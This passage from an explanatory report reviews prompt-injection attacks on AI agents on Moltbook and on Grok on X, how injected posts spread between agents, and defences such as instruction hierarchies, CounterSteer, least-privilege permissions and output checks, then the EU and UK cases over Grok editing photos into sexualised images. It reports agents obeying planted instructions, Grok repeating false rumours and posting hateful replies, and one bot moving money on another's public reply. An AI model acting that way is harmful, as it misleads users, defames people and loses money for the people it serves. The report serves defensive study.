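10a Labs found that 18.28% of posts were harmful. Most of these were "manipulative" (12.88% of all posts), a category that includes flattery, appeals to fear and anti-human rhetoric. 10a Labs warns that its classifier may have put too many posts in this category. Another 3.7% were toxic. Only 1.48%, or 3,378 posts, were malicious in a stricter sense, such as attempts to scam, steal passwords or keys, or get an agent to run commands.

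A small share can still reach most readers. If malicious posts were spread evenly and an agent read 15 new posts at each heartbeat, the chance of meeting at least one would be

$$1-(1-0.0148)^{15} \approx 0.20$$

and after ten heartbeats it would be about 89%. In reality the posts came in bursts, so many agents would have seen none for long periods and others a great many. 10a Labs did not measure whether any agent obeyed.

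The widely repeated claim that one actor was behind most of the attacks comes from *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem* (Riegler and Gautam, 2026). Riegler and Gautam, of the Norwegian research institute Simula, studied 19,802 posts and 2,812 comments from the first three days. Their published abstract attributes 61% of "API injection attempts" and 86% of "manipulation content" to a single malicious actor.

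In the full report, the 61% is 17 of 28 comments that contained commands for operating the site, and the 86% is 18 of 21 matches for manipulative phrases. The sample covered about 1% of the comments on Moltbook at the time. Riegler and Gautam also found 506 posts with prompt injections. A different account was the most active in those posts, and it wrote 60 of them, or 12%. So the claim that one actor produced most of the injection attempts is wrong for the posts and rests on very few examples for the comments. The abstract also says the techniques are effective, but the researchers didn't count how many attempts succeeded.

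10a Labs has better evidence that a few people could flood the site. On 31 January, two accounts, which it thinks one operator controlled, published 7,179 posts, almost 5,000 of them in a single minute. Of the 7,179 posts, 1,884 contained hidden instructions to upvote posts and follow accounts. That is more than half the size of the malicious category, yet the largest group of similar posts in that category makes up only about 6% of it. The classifier apparently put most of the 1,884 posts in other categories, in which case 1.48% understates how common injections were.

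A third study, *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026), searched for attacks by their wording. It covered 27,269 agents over nine days and found 15,915 attacks in posts and comments. Of these, 61.5% were commands for operating the site, 31.9% were attempts at persuasion and 3.7% were conventional prompt injections. The researchers argue from post scores that persuasion worked best. Attack posts averaged 309 points, compared with 51 for other posts, and the four highest-scoring posts on the site were all attempts at persuasion.

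Those four posts, which together had about 2.77 million points, account for much of the difference. Even if each of the 15,915 attacks was a separate post, the four received at least 56% of all points given to attack posts, and the rest averaged at most 136. The scores are also suspect, since the top post had 730,718 upvotes but the dataset includes only 27,269 agents.

The replies are more informative than the votes. *Agents in the Wild* reports that 4.9% of replies to attack posts were compliant, 7.5% warned others or reported the post, and 17.0% discussed it as an interesting idea. An agent can say it has done something without doing it, so the 4.9% figure measures only stated compliance.

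### What spread from one agent to another

A post that steers one agent can spread if that agent passes it on. Moltbook makes this easier because agents can reply or publish without asking their owners. Agents also return on a schedule, and some posts stayed at the top of the "Hot" page for more than 17 days, so the same agents downloaded them repeatedly. Anything an agent saves in its memory or installs as a skill can remain after the site deletes the post.

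Suppose $N$ agents each check the feed every $T$ minutes, a post stays among the newest for $w$ minutes, and a share $p$ of the agents that read it publish a copy. The average number of copies from each post is then

$$R = N \cdot \frac{w}{T} \cdot p$$

The post keeps spreading if $R$ is above one and dies out if $R$ is below one. With 1,000 agents, a 30-minute heartbeat and one minute of visibility, about 33 agents would read each post, and roughly 3% of them would have to copy it for it to keep spreading. With a four-hour heartbeat, about four agents would read it, and 24% would have to copy it. Spam therefore protected the agents to some extent by burying harmful posts along with everything else.

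Nobody has measured $p$. Zenity Labs saw other agents republish variations of its posts, and it links to three examples. This is the clearest observation of steering that moved from agent to agent on Moltbook, but it covers only one step. Zenity Labs doesn't report whether the copies brought any visitors to its page or whether anyone copied the copies.

Repeated text can also look like contagion when one person is responsible for it. *Agents in the Wild* found an identical message about creating a cryptocurrency token 2,411 times under 136 agent names, and attributes all of them to a single operation. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) found that four accounts wrote 32% of all comments, with their timing coordinated to less than a second.

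The influence of a thread's opening post seems to fade quickly. Li estimates that the post's measured features have a half-life of 0.58 reply levels in threads that people started and 0.72 in threads that agents started on their own. Even at the slower rate, only $2^{-1/0.72}$, or 38%, remains after one reply level. A copy published as a new post would avoid this fading because it starts its own thread.

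Larger outbreaks are still only predictions. Zenity Labs warns that an attacker could use the same method to spread worms, which are programs that copy themselves from machine to machine. In *Lessons from Moltbook*, Tran (2026) discusses how a poorly secured forum of agents could help people scale up fraud and influence operations. Riegler and Gautam describe the 1.5 million registered accounts as a possible "dormant botnet", a network of machines waiting for an attacker's orders. This last prediction is the weakest, because an account with no agent running it cannot carry out orders.

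Agents also warn each other about malicious posts. Zenity Labs' *Agent-to-Agent Exploitation in the Wild*, which examines attacks by unknown people on the live site, describes an account that posted an emotional story to draw agents to its other posts, which contained instructions for transferring cryptocurrency. Some agents explained the trick in the comments and told others not to process the text. Zenity Labs could not verify that any transfer had succeeded. The warnings may have helped agents that read the comments, but an agent that downloaded only the post would have missed them.

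### How many agents, and how autonomous

Anyone could inflate Moltbook's account numbers by registering millions of agents with a simple script, and the site had no way to check whether a poster was an AI. *Hacking Moltbook*, a report by the cloud security company Wiz, found that about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million agents the site advertised, or 88 agents per person. When Meta bought Moltbook, the site claimed 2.8 million agents, but owners had verified just under 200,000 of them on X, according to Tom's Guide's *Meta just snapped up Moltbook, the 'Reddit for AI'*.

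The ratio of 88 to one shows that the number of accounts is a poor guide to the number of independent participants. It doesn't by itself show that people wrote the posts, since one person can own many working agents. The 39,500 or so accounts in 10a Labs' data were under 3% of the advertised total. Comment counts are also misleading. Zenity Labs thinks that agents commented again each time they returned to the same old posts, which could help explain how a single post collected over 113,000 comments.

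Wiz also found Moltbook's database open to the public. An outsider could take over any agent's account until late on 31 January, and could rewrite any post until early on 1 February. Wiz confirmed this by changing a post. The Next Web reports that one dramatic viral post came from a person who used this flaw to write under an agent's name. No one can be sure who wrote the most famous posts, because an attacker could have altered any post from the first few days.

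The site later added a test meant to keep humans out, but 10a Labs says people can pass it by hand or with the help of a language model. Owners also don't need to get around the test to post their own words. Zenity Labs notes that an OpenClaw agent will publish an exact text if its owner tells it to.

Li tried to separate autonomous posting from human prompting by timing. An agent that follows its heartbeat should post at fairly regular intervals, while a person who prompts it will do so at odd moments. For each of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, he calculated the *coefficient of variation*:

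$$\text{CoV} = \frac{\text{standard deviation of the gaps between posts}}{\text{average gap}}$$

He treated the 15.3% of accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% above 1.0 as influenced by people. The rest fell in between. None of the six viral phenomena he traced, including the lobster religion and the claims of consciousness, began with a clearly autonomous agent.

The threshold for autonomy is strict. Consider an agent that wakes on a perfect schedule and posts with probability $q$ each time. The gaps between its posts then have

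$$\text{CoV} = \sqrt{1-q}$$

so it falls below 0.5 only if it posts at more than three quarters of its heartbeats. An agent that posts at one heartbeat in ten scores 0.95 and lands in the middle group, although nobody is prompting it. Moltbook's instructions tell agents to post when they have something to share, so many unsupervised agents would probably fail Li's test. The method also makes the opposite mistake when a person schedules scripted posts at regular intervals.

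Li's better evidence comes from the shutdown that followed the security breach. The site was down for about 44 hours and cancelled every agent's key, so owners had to reconnect their agents themselves. Among the accounts that posted in the first six hours afterwards, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. The irregular accounts evidently had attentive owners, but an owner who reconnects an agent promptly may still leave it to write its own posts.

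*Agents in the Wild* adds that activity peaked during North American and European business hours, and infers from this that people were running most agents interactively. But agents running unattended would show the same pattern if their owners switched off their computers at night. The study found signs of coordination, such as shared naming patterns or duplicate posts, in 13.7% of agents.

Whoever wrote the posts and comments, there was little back-and-forth. In the same study, only 4.1% of pairs of agents that interacted did so in both directions, and 88.8% of comments replied directly to a post instead of to another comment. Holtz (2026), in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, concludes that the activity was either largely a thin imitation of human behaviour online or a kind of social life very different from ours. De Marzo and colleagues found that activity and popularity on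 the site followed many of the same statistical patterns as in human communities. These patterns are weak evidence of autonomy, because people running fleets of bots could also produce a few very active accounts and many quiet ones.

Riegler told an interviewer that Moltbook seemed like a sophisticated cryptocurrency scam in which humans were manipulating the bots, according to Simula's *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale*. That is a fair description of much of the content, but agents that read the site are still at risk because a malicious instruction does the same damage whether a person or a program wrote it.

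### Where people and agents mix

In Zenity Labs' offline test, agents ignored crude commands but engaged with posts that looked like normal discussion. This finding is the most likely to hold on other sites, because it depended on how widely used models read posts and not on Moltbook's crowded feed. Models that summarised web pages also rarely obeyed explicit commands, but research agents often repeated a planted recommendation. A moderator on X or Reddit who removes only text that looks like an attack will probably miss the posts that steer models most effectively.

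Scheduled reading is a risk on any site. Suppose Ana has an agent check her town's forum every half hour for news of the bridge and book the ferry when necessary. The ferry owner's fake commuters could get her to pay for a crossing without her seeing their posts. If the agent had saved their claim in its memory, it could repeat the mistake even after the moderators deleted the posts. Grok's public account, by contrast, answers when somebody tags it, so at least one person is likely to read the result.

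The attack rates apply much less well to other platforms. They come from the first weeks of a site with weak security and little moderation, whose users had chosen to give experimental software broad powers. An established platform has spam filters and years of information about its accounts. Most of its readers are people, who can't pass on a post at every heartbeat as an agent can, and who can report posts that seem strange.

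Mixing people and agents on one site removes an advantage Moltbook had, since every account there was at least supposed to be a machine. On a mixed site, neither a reader nor a model can easily tell whether ten replies that agree come from ten people or from one person's agents. A harmful chain of actions also doesn't need a large network. The loss from Grok's wallet on X required only that one bot obey another's public reply, and none of the studies of Moltbook documents a loss as clear.

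## Safeguards a platform can build, tested against these cases

A spending limit would have stopped nearly all of the payment from Grok's wallet, which lost money because other software acted on Grok's words. It could not have kept Grok from naming an invented man as the hero of Bondi Beach, where the words themselves did the harm. A platform can add protections at each step as text moves from a post into the model and out as a reply, and these protections differ a good deal in what they can catch.

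### Choosing and labelling what the model reads

A platform can start by listing every field that its software puts into the context and removing those the model doesn't need. Grok can usually explain a post without its author's biography, though it may need the biography when a user asks whether an account claims to belong to a doctor. If the model needs a field, the platform can check it as strictly as the main post. X banned links from the text of promoted posts but apparently left the "From:" field unchecked.

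Formatting also affects how often models obey planted commands. In tests by Khodayari and colleagues, models obeyed up to 8% of them in plain text, but only 0.2% to 1.1% when the software kept the page's structure. Keeping the structure makes the input longer and so more expensive to process.

Software can also label each passage with its author. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) concludes that nearly all attacks through an agent's tools work because the text a tool returns enters the context without a label showing how far to trust it. But a language model processes the label as more text and may ignore it. *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) compared several defences on one model and found that marking retrieved text as material lowered the success rate of planted instructions only from 48.3% to 42.0%.

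Labels are more dependable when ordinary software uses them. Before Grok answers a question about breaking news, a program could group the retrieved posts by the page they link to or the video they copy, and count each group once. The posts naming Edward Crabtree would then have counted as little more than one source, a website set up the same day. The program could also give new accounts less weight, but in the first hours after an attack this could discount a real witness who opened an account that morning and favor an old account that is repeating a wrong guess. X has the data to try such weights on past events but does not seem to have published a test.

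### Training a model to rank instructions

OpenAI trains its models to follow an *instruction hierarchy*, in which the operator's instructions outrank the user's, and the user's outrank any text that a search or another tool returns. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define it as a process of elimination. Let $B_0$ be the set of all possible answers. Take the instructions in order of rank, and let $C_i$ be the answers that instruction $i$ allows. Then

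$$B_i = \begin{cases} B_{i-1} \cap C_i & \text{if some answer satisfies both} \\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A low-ranking instruction therefore counts only if the model can obey it without breaking a higher one.

The researchers trained GPT-5-Mini on simple tasks, such as keeping a PIN secret, while another model wrote messages designed to make it fail. A short program graded each answer. The researchers also added harmless requests that looked forbidden, so the model could not score well by refusing everything.

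They then paid 127 people to attack the trained model, with a bounty for success. The testers defeated the original model in 36.2% of tasks and the trained one in 11.7%. The share of planted instructions that the model resisted rose from 44% to 100% on OpenAI's internal test set, but only from 88% to 91% on CyberSecEval 2, a public benchmark. The training also made the model slightly less pleasant to use. Its win rate in chat comparisons with an older OpenAI model fell from 71% to 66%, and a score for user preference fell from 0.46 to 0.40.

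Ranking instructions cannot help when the operator's own instruction is at fault. In July 2025, the revived lines about tone came from xAI, so a model that understood the hierarchy perfectly would have followed them, and might even have followed them more faithfully. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports a similar side effect, in which the model became better at obeying system prompts and therefore more vulnerable to prompts that encourage misuse. In xAI's test of such prompts, the violation rate rose from 20% for Grok 4.1 to 32% for Grok 4.20.

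### Detecting or suppressing planted instructions

Other defences try to find a planted instruction or weaken its effect on the model. Russinovich, who works at Microsoft and designed CounterSteer, compared it with rival defences on AgentDojo. This benchmark gives an agent a task in a simulated world, such as paying a bill, and hides an attacker's instruction in data that the agent's tools return. The table shows his results for gpt-oss-20b, an open model, on 180 attacks. "Usefulness kept" compares the ordinary tasks the agent completed with the defence on and off, when there was no attack.

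| Defence | What it does | Attacks that succeeded | Usefulness kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 48.3% | |
| Spotlighting | Marks retrieved text as material | 42.0% | 92.5% |
| Prompt sandwich | Repeats the original instructions after the retrieved text | 31.6% | 88.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | Deletes text that a classifier flags | 20.5% | 100% |
| PIGuard | Does the same with a stricter classifier | 1.1% | 58.2% |
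| CounterSteer | Alters how the model represents retrieved text | 9.1% | 90.6% |

PIGuard blocked almost every attack, but it deleted so much harmless text that the agent lost over 40% of its usefulness. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 raised no false alarms on harmless tasks but missed many attacks. When it caught one, it removed the whole message, including information the agent needed. The agent's score for useful work under attack fell from 0.55 without a defence to 0.31 with Prompt Guard 2.

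CounterSteer leaves the text in place. A model represents each token as a long list of numbers, $h$. Russinovich compared cases in which a model followed a planted instruction with cases in which it resisted, and used the average difference as a direction $d$. The software then pushes every retrieved token away from that direction and restores the original length of the list:

$$h' = \|h\| \, \frac{h - \alpha \sigma d}{\|h - \alpha \sigma d\|}$$

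Here $\alpha$ is the strength of the push and $\sigma$ is how much the numbers normally vary along $d$. The method adds almost no delay and doesn't depend on identifying suspicious passages. But it requires access to the model's internals, which a company has only if it runs the model itself. It can also worsen the model's reasoning. When Russinovich put multiple-choice questions inside the altered text, accuracy fell by 10.8 percentage points.

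CounterSteer would have a further weakness on X. AgentDojo treats all tool output as suspect and the user's text as trusted, but on X a user's question may contain text copied from a stranger, which CounterSteer would leave unaltered.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) shows that determined attackers have defeated many published defences. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) still found no model fully robust.

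### Why a fluent false claim gets through

All these methods act on text that contains an instruction, but "Edward Crabtree disarmed the gunman" doesn't contain one. In the hierarchy, the sentence forbids no answer, so $C_i$ contains every possible answer and $B_i = B_{i-1}$. There is no conflict to resolve, so the claim reaches the model as ordinary information.

Retrieval would be pointless if a model ignored everything it retrieved. Russinovich designed CounterSteer to stop a model from treating a retrieved passage as a command while keeping the information in it, so false information gets through even when the method works perfectly. For example, every defence he tried on gpt-oss-20b did worst on his banking tests, because the user had asked the agent to pay the bill in a document and the successful attacks added a false item to that bill.

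Style is no better than grammar for detecting planted text. The filter for improbable text failed on research agents because the planted recommendations read more smoothly than many real comments.

A platform has to look for evidence outside the sentence, such as a second source that didn't copy the first, or the website's registration date. This takes time, and in the first hour after an attack there may be nothing to find. Grok can then say it cannot verify the claim, as it did with the rumour about General Qaani. Users who wanted an answer would find that less useful, and Grok would sometimes withhold information that later proved correct.

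### Limiting what the model can do

*Least privilege* means giving a program only the powers its task needs. Software outside the model enforces the limit, so the limit holds even if a post has fooled the model. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) tested this on AgentDojo with seL4, an operating-system kernel that can refuse any function call a program lacks permission to make. With every function available, attacks succeeded in 48% of cases. When the researchers allowed only the functions each task needed, the kernel refused all 2,095 forbidden calls that the fooled model tried.

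An attacker can still misuse a permitted function. An agent that has to pay a bill must be able to send money, and someone could try to change the recipient. *AGENTCAP* (2026) therefore describes a system that also checks the details of each call and rejects a protected detail that trusted text doesn't support. On AgentDojo, the system cut the attack success rate from 45.6% to 5.1% on GPT-4o and from 33.2% to zero on GPT-5.4, with almost no loss of useful work under attack. On another benchmark, it reduced useful work by three to four percentage points. Some of the attacks that still worked on GPT-4o only required the agent to write something, which a check on function calls doesn't cover.

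Someone also has to decide which permissions a task needs. In *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026), software derived a plan from the user's request before the agent read anything else. Holding the agent to the plan cut successful attacks by about 93%, but at least 15% of harmless tasks needed a tool that the plan had left out. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, split the work among a planner, a gate that approves actions, an executor and an auditor. Each approval worked once, for one exact command. The attack success rate fell from 98.3% to 7.7%, but the system refused 11.1% of legitimate actions.

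Many of these percentages may describe older models that are easier to fool, but platforms still have good reason not to wait for better models to make permissions unnecessary. In a pilot for the auditing study, a different agent read the planted text in 20 runs and never obeyed it. But *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) ran a larger test, with 500 attacks per model in each setting, and found that more capable models were easier to misdirect. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The paper suggests that skill at following complex instructions is part of the problem.

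CaMeL, a design from 2025, separates planning from reading. Suppose Ana asks an agent to book the ferry if her bridge is shut. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains the method, one model receives only her request and writes the steps as a short program. A second model reads the forum posts and returns "shut" or "open", but can't add steps. The software tags that value with its origin and checks the tag against a policy before acting. A stranger's post therefore can't make the agent open Ana's mailbox. It can still supply a false "shut", and the agent will book the ferry unless the policy bars forum posts from triggering a payment.

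Reports differ on how much CaMeL reduces task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo with comparable task performance. Garby (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found that switching on CaMeL's policy checks halved its usefulness on the banking tasks. Both can be true, since the checks probably interfere most with tasks that consist of copying details from a document into a payment.

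Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simpler test for designers. It lists three properties of an agent:

- it processes untrustworthy input;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change something or communicate with the outside.

Meta argues that until prompt injection can be reliably detected, an agent should have at most two of three abilities within one session: reading untrusted content, accessing private data or sensitive systems, and changing things or communicating externally. If it needs all three, a person or another reliable check must approve its actions. Perplexity's Comet had all three when it read a Reddit thread, opened the user's mailbox and posted a reply. Many of the agents on Moltbook also have all three, because they read strangers' posts and write their own from a machine that holds their owner's files.

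Ana's ferry agent could comply by asking her before it pays, while still reading the forum and holding her card details. This would be less convenient, especially if she wanted it to act while she slept. She might also stop reading the requests after the first twenty, and Meta acknowledges that users sometimes confirm warnings blindly.

The case of Grok's wallet shows a gap in the rule, because a designer could have passed Grok and Bankrbot separately even though together they had all three properties. Grok read strangers' posts and published replies, but had little access to anything sensitive. Bankrbot had the wallet, could move money, and treated Grok's account as a trusted owner. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) addresses this gap more directly by telling companies to check whom an agent is acting for, because a valid credential doesn't establish which actions its holder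 has authorised.

The rule also allows a public bot to read and publish anything, as long as it has no private data. Meta says the rule does not protect against misinformation in an agent's answer.

### Checking replies before publication

A program can inspect the finished reply before the platform posts it. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defence setups for a model that had to keep secrets, using an attacking program that learned from its failed attempts. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The one that held was ordinary code that checked the model's output, and it let through no secrets in 15,000 attacks.

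Such a check is so reliable because the developers know what the secret looks like. A platform can write similar rules for a login code, a web address or a tag that calls a payment bot, but it has no list of the false things Grok could say about a stranger.

For those, it needs a second model as a judge. When Guo and colleagues added one to their trained model, testers' success fell further, from 11.7% to 7.1%. This requires another run of a model for every reply, and the judge will sometimes be wrong. Suppose Grok writes a million replies a day, about its rate in late August 2025, and 0.09% of them are as offensive as those that the Detoxify program flagged. A judge that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would hold back about 810 bad replies and 10,000 good ones. Only one in thirteen of the held replies would deserve it:

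$$\frac{0.9 \times 900}{0.9 \times 900 + 0.01 \times 999{,}100} \approx 0.075$$

Deleting 10,000 good replies a day might be acceptable if Grok could generate new ones. Having people review all 10,000 would be slow and expensive.

Links are easier to deal with than insults. A scanner can compare each address with lists of known malicious sites and follow it to see where it leads, though it may miss a site that criminals registered an hour ago. X could avoid the problem by stopping Grok from repeating any address from an advertisement. Users would lose very little, because X already forbids those links in the advertisement.

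Limits on how often one account can call the bot make repeated attempts harder. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker limited to ten attempts has less than a 10% chance of succeeding even once. Most users would never notice such a limit, since about three quarters of those in Bobek and colleagues' sample had tagged Grok only once. The scammers who used Grok to post links had hundreds of accounts, so X would also have to recognise accounts that act together.

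### Releasing, stopping and correcting

A *staged release* gives an update to a small share of conversations first. The number of replies that a faulty update affects is

$$\text{replies} = r \times s \times t$$

where $r$ is the number of replies per hour, $s$ is the share of conversations that get the update and $t$ is the number of hours until someone withdraws it. At 42,000 replies an hour, the July 2025 update would have affected about 680,000 in its sixteen hours. With 1% of conversations and a withdrawal after one hour, the figure is 420. Most of those replies would have been harmless in either case.

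A small trial can only reveal common faults. If one reply in a hundred is hateful, 420 replies will almost certainly include some. If only one in ten thousand is hateful, the chance of seeing any is about 4%. The company can run the trial longer, which delays every improvement, or try the update on stored hostile threads before anyone sees its replies.

To make later investigation possible, a platform's logs should keep the whole context behind each reply, including the fields that software added, because the visible thread may not contain the cause. With such a log, xAI could have established within minutes whether the August 2026 accusations against Musk came from a biography that Grok retrieved or from text that X attached. Storage costs money, and the logs would preserve deleted posts, so a company needs rules about who can read them and how long to keep them.

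An off switch is easy to build. xAI evidently had one, because it disabled Grok's account in July 2025, but it took more than sixteen hours to do so. A platform can decide in advance what should trigger the switch, such as a sudden rise in user reports, and give the staff on duty the authority to act. Switching everything off also removes correct answers, possibly during an emergency. Stopping replies on one subject, or withholding only verdicts about named people, would preserve more of those answers.

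Corrections should reach the people who saw the mistake. Grok usually corrected itself by giving a better answer to the next person who asked, and the wrong answer stayed up. X could mark the original reply as wrong, link to the correction and notify everyone who had seen it. The median reply in Bobek and colleagues' sample had 44 impressions, so a correction would usually require a few dozen notifications. People who had seen only a screenshot of the reply would not get the label or the notification.

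### What the companies say they do

xAI has published Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, since May 2025. It started after what it called an unauthorised change had led Grok to post unprompted replies about "white genocide", as *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts* reported. The instructions told Grok to be "extremely skeptical". xAI's GitHub page describes the collection as covering both the chat assistant and the public @grok bot.

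In July 2025, xAI used the prompt to fix two faults in Grok 4. The model had been searching for Musk's opinions when users asked for its own, so xAI added a line, quoted by Willison, requiring its answers to come from "independent analysis". Grok had also searched for its surname and found the "MechaHitler" meme. A copy of the prompt, *GROK 4 NEW Jul 13 2025* (2025), contains an instruction that outside sources on Grok's identity "cannot be trusted" and that Grok should avoid searching for them. This input safeguard covers only one subject and depends on the model following the instruction.

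Published prompts help outsiders only if they are complete. Willison found that one of the July 2025 lines was missing from xAI's published prompts and suggested that the company update them automatically instead of by hand. In *Making AI Safe Requires More Than Constraining Its Instructions*, Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026) object to relying even on complete prompts, because a written instruction is not evidence of what a system does. The July failure supports their objection, since the revived lines seemed mostly harmless to read.

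xAI's test results are more informative, but it has not reported them consistently. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) put the success rate of AgentDojo attacks at 5% with the model's reasoning mode on and 1% with it off. Five months later, the Grok 4.20 card gave 33%. It did not mention the earlier figures or explain the rise, which could reflect a weaker model or a harder version of the test. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), dated the day after the profile incident, gives no result for planted instructions at all. It reports on *jailbreaks*, in which users try to talk a model out of its own rules.

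The Grok 4.6 card also describes filters that run on some of xAI's products and cover child abuse material, self-harm, weapons and similar dangers. Its examples do not include false accusations against named people. xAI had not yet put this model on X when it published the card.

xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) says that the company monitors the public's conversations with Grok on X and responds rapidly to risks. But Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) reports that a flaw letting attackers steal users' chats still worked on 20 August, although researchers had told xAI about it in June.

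Meta calls prompt injection a "fundamental, unsolved weakness" in all language models. It offers developers Prompt Guard and LlamaFirewall, a program that coordinates several protections. In its document on the Rule of Two, however, Meta doesn't say which of its own products follow the rule. In the test on Threads, the assistant reads strangers' posts and replies in public, so if it follows the rule, it cannot also use the asker's private data unless someone approves the reply.

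Reddit's stated measures focus on accounts more than on language models. Its checks on coordinated posting, false votes and suspicious accounts also protect other companies' chatbots, because they can remove text before a chatbot retrieves it.

### Which safeguards would have helped

Nobody has rerun these incidents with the safeguards in place, so the marks in the table are judgements based on the published accounts. "Model" covers ranking instructions and detecting or suppressing planted ones. For training data, "inputs" means filtering comments before training.

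| Case | Inputs | Model | Actions | Outputs | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful replies, July 2025 | Missed | Missed | Missed | Reduced | Reduced |
| Breaking-news rumours | Reduced | Missed | Missed | Reduced | Reduced |
| Links under advertisements | Prevented | Missed | Missed | Prevented | Reduced |
| Profile text, August 2026 | Prevented | Reduced | Missed | Reduced | Reduced |
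| Grok's wallet | Prevented | Missed | Prevented | Prevented | Missed |
| Comet and the Reddit comment | Reduced | Reduced | Prevented | Reduced | Missed |
| Planted recommendation | Reduced | Missed | Missed | Reduced | Missed |
| Comments in training data | Reduced | Missed | Missed | Reduced | Reduced |
| Links on Moltbook | Reduced | Reduced | Prevented | Missed | Reduced |

"Prevented" appears only where software could apply a fixed rule, such as leaving out a field, removing a link, ignoring Grok's account or asking the owner before acting. No such rule works for rumours and recommendations, because a true statement can have the same form as a false one.

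Better inputs would not have prevented Grok's hateful replies in July 2025. Labels could have shown it who wrote each post in a thread, but it was instructed to match the tone of the posts regardless of who wrote them.

Changing the model so that it ranks instructions or suppresses some of them would also have missed those replies, because the faulty lines had the operator's authority. The rumours, the advertisement links and the planted recommendation contained no instructions for these methods to act on. In the wallet case, Grok translated a message as its user had asked, and Bankrbot followed an instruction it treated as coming from the wallet's owner, so neither program had conflicting instructions. These methods act on the context, but comments in training data have already changed the model's weights by the time someone asks a question.

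Limits on actions would not have prevented six of the cases, because each required only the ability to write a reply, which a bot that answers questions must have. In four of them, Grok insulted people, repeated a rumour, copied out a link or read a biography aloud. In the other two, a research agent recommended an invented restaurant and a model absorbed a planted opinion in training.

Checks on outputs would have missed the Moltbook links because the agents opened them without publishing anything.

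Operational safeguards would not have prevented the damage in the wallet and Comet cases because it was done before a person could step in. A single message set off the transfer, and an attacker can use a login code within seconds. Logs could have helped trace the money afterwards. With the planted recommendation, staff would have had no reason to open the logs, since one more restaurant in a long private report looks normal.

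## What a risk assessment before launch must cover

A *pre-deployment risk assessment* is a company's documented study of what harm a feature could cause, completed before release. The timing matters because staff rarely open a log until someone has noticed a problem, and by then the feature has usually harmed somebody. European and British law already require these assessments from platforms like X. The case now testing those laws began with ordinary photographs.

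### Photographs that Grok edited

In late December 2025, X users found they could reply to a stranger's photograph, tag Grok and tell it to undress the person. Grok edited the picture and published the result in the thread. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes that users did this to pictures of children, and that some edits showed children suffering physical harm.

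The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days, and that about 23,000 of them appeared to show children. It worked from a random sample of 20,000 out of roughly 4.6 million images. The estimate for children is therefore based on about a hundred images, and sampling error alone could make it a fifth too high or too low. Vergnolle treats 23,000 as a minimum, which the method does not support. The New York Times counted more cautiously and estimated 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. The campaign group did not examine the prompts, so its totals may include images of imaginary people as well as edited photos of real people.

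Grok was obeying a user who had replied to an ordinary post, a holiday photograph, with a harmful instruction. Defences against planted instructions would have done nothing, because the instruction came from the user. The victim had only posted a picture, or appeared in one that somebody else posted.

X first let only paying subscribers edit images in replies. *EU opens probe into Musk's Grok chatbot* (Jones, 2026) reports that on 14 January 2026 X announced wider restrictions on editing pictures of real people. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, called this a "welcome development" but continued investigating, according to *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes* by the law firm CMS. Reuters found that Grok was still making sexualised images of people even when users told it that the people had not consented, according to *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (The News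 International, 2026).

X could have found the original fault in an afternoon of testing. Apps that undress people in photographs had been notorious for years, so a tester could have tried the obvious requests on pictures of consenting adult colleagues.

### Two investigations without a decision

The European Commission opened a formal case on 26 January 2026. It is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into its platform, and whether X sent the Commission a special report on Grok's functions before deploying them (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Commission had already questioned X about Grok, including the antisemitic posts of mid-2025, according to IT-Online's copy of the announcement.

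While the case is open, the Commission can impose interim measures or accept commitments from X (Mann, 2026, *EC probes Grok, X*). It can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for a breach. On 3 December 2026, Vergnolle still treated the outcome as undecided.

Ofcom had opened its own investigation two weeks earlier, on 12 January. According to the regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert, Ofcom announced an audit in February in which its researchers would test X and Grok from accounts and devices that Ofcom controlled. On 14 October, Ofcom narrowed the case by setting aside its questions about children's access, after X fixed a problem that had let some accounts reach pornography without proving their age.

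Ofcom's investigation of X still covers the duty to assess the risk of illegal content. According to *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), Ofcom is still gathering evidence and has not reached provisional findings. It promised another update before the end of the year. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

### What the law requires

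The EU's Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union. Article 34 requires these platforms to identify, analyse and assess the systemic risks that arise from the design, functioning or use of their services. They must do so at least once a year and before they deploy functions likely to have a critical impact on those risks.

The article groups the risks into four categories: illegal content; fundamental rights; public debate, elections and public security; and a last category that includes gender-based violence, public health, children and people's well-being. An assessment must be specific to the service and weigh how severe and probable each risk is. It must also consider deliberate manipulation, automated misuse and differences between regions and languages. A platform that followed these requirements closely would already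 be testing its bot with planted posts in several languages.

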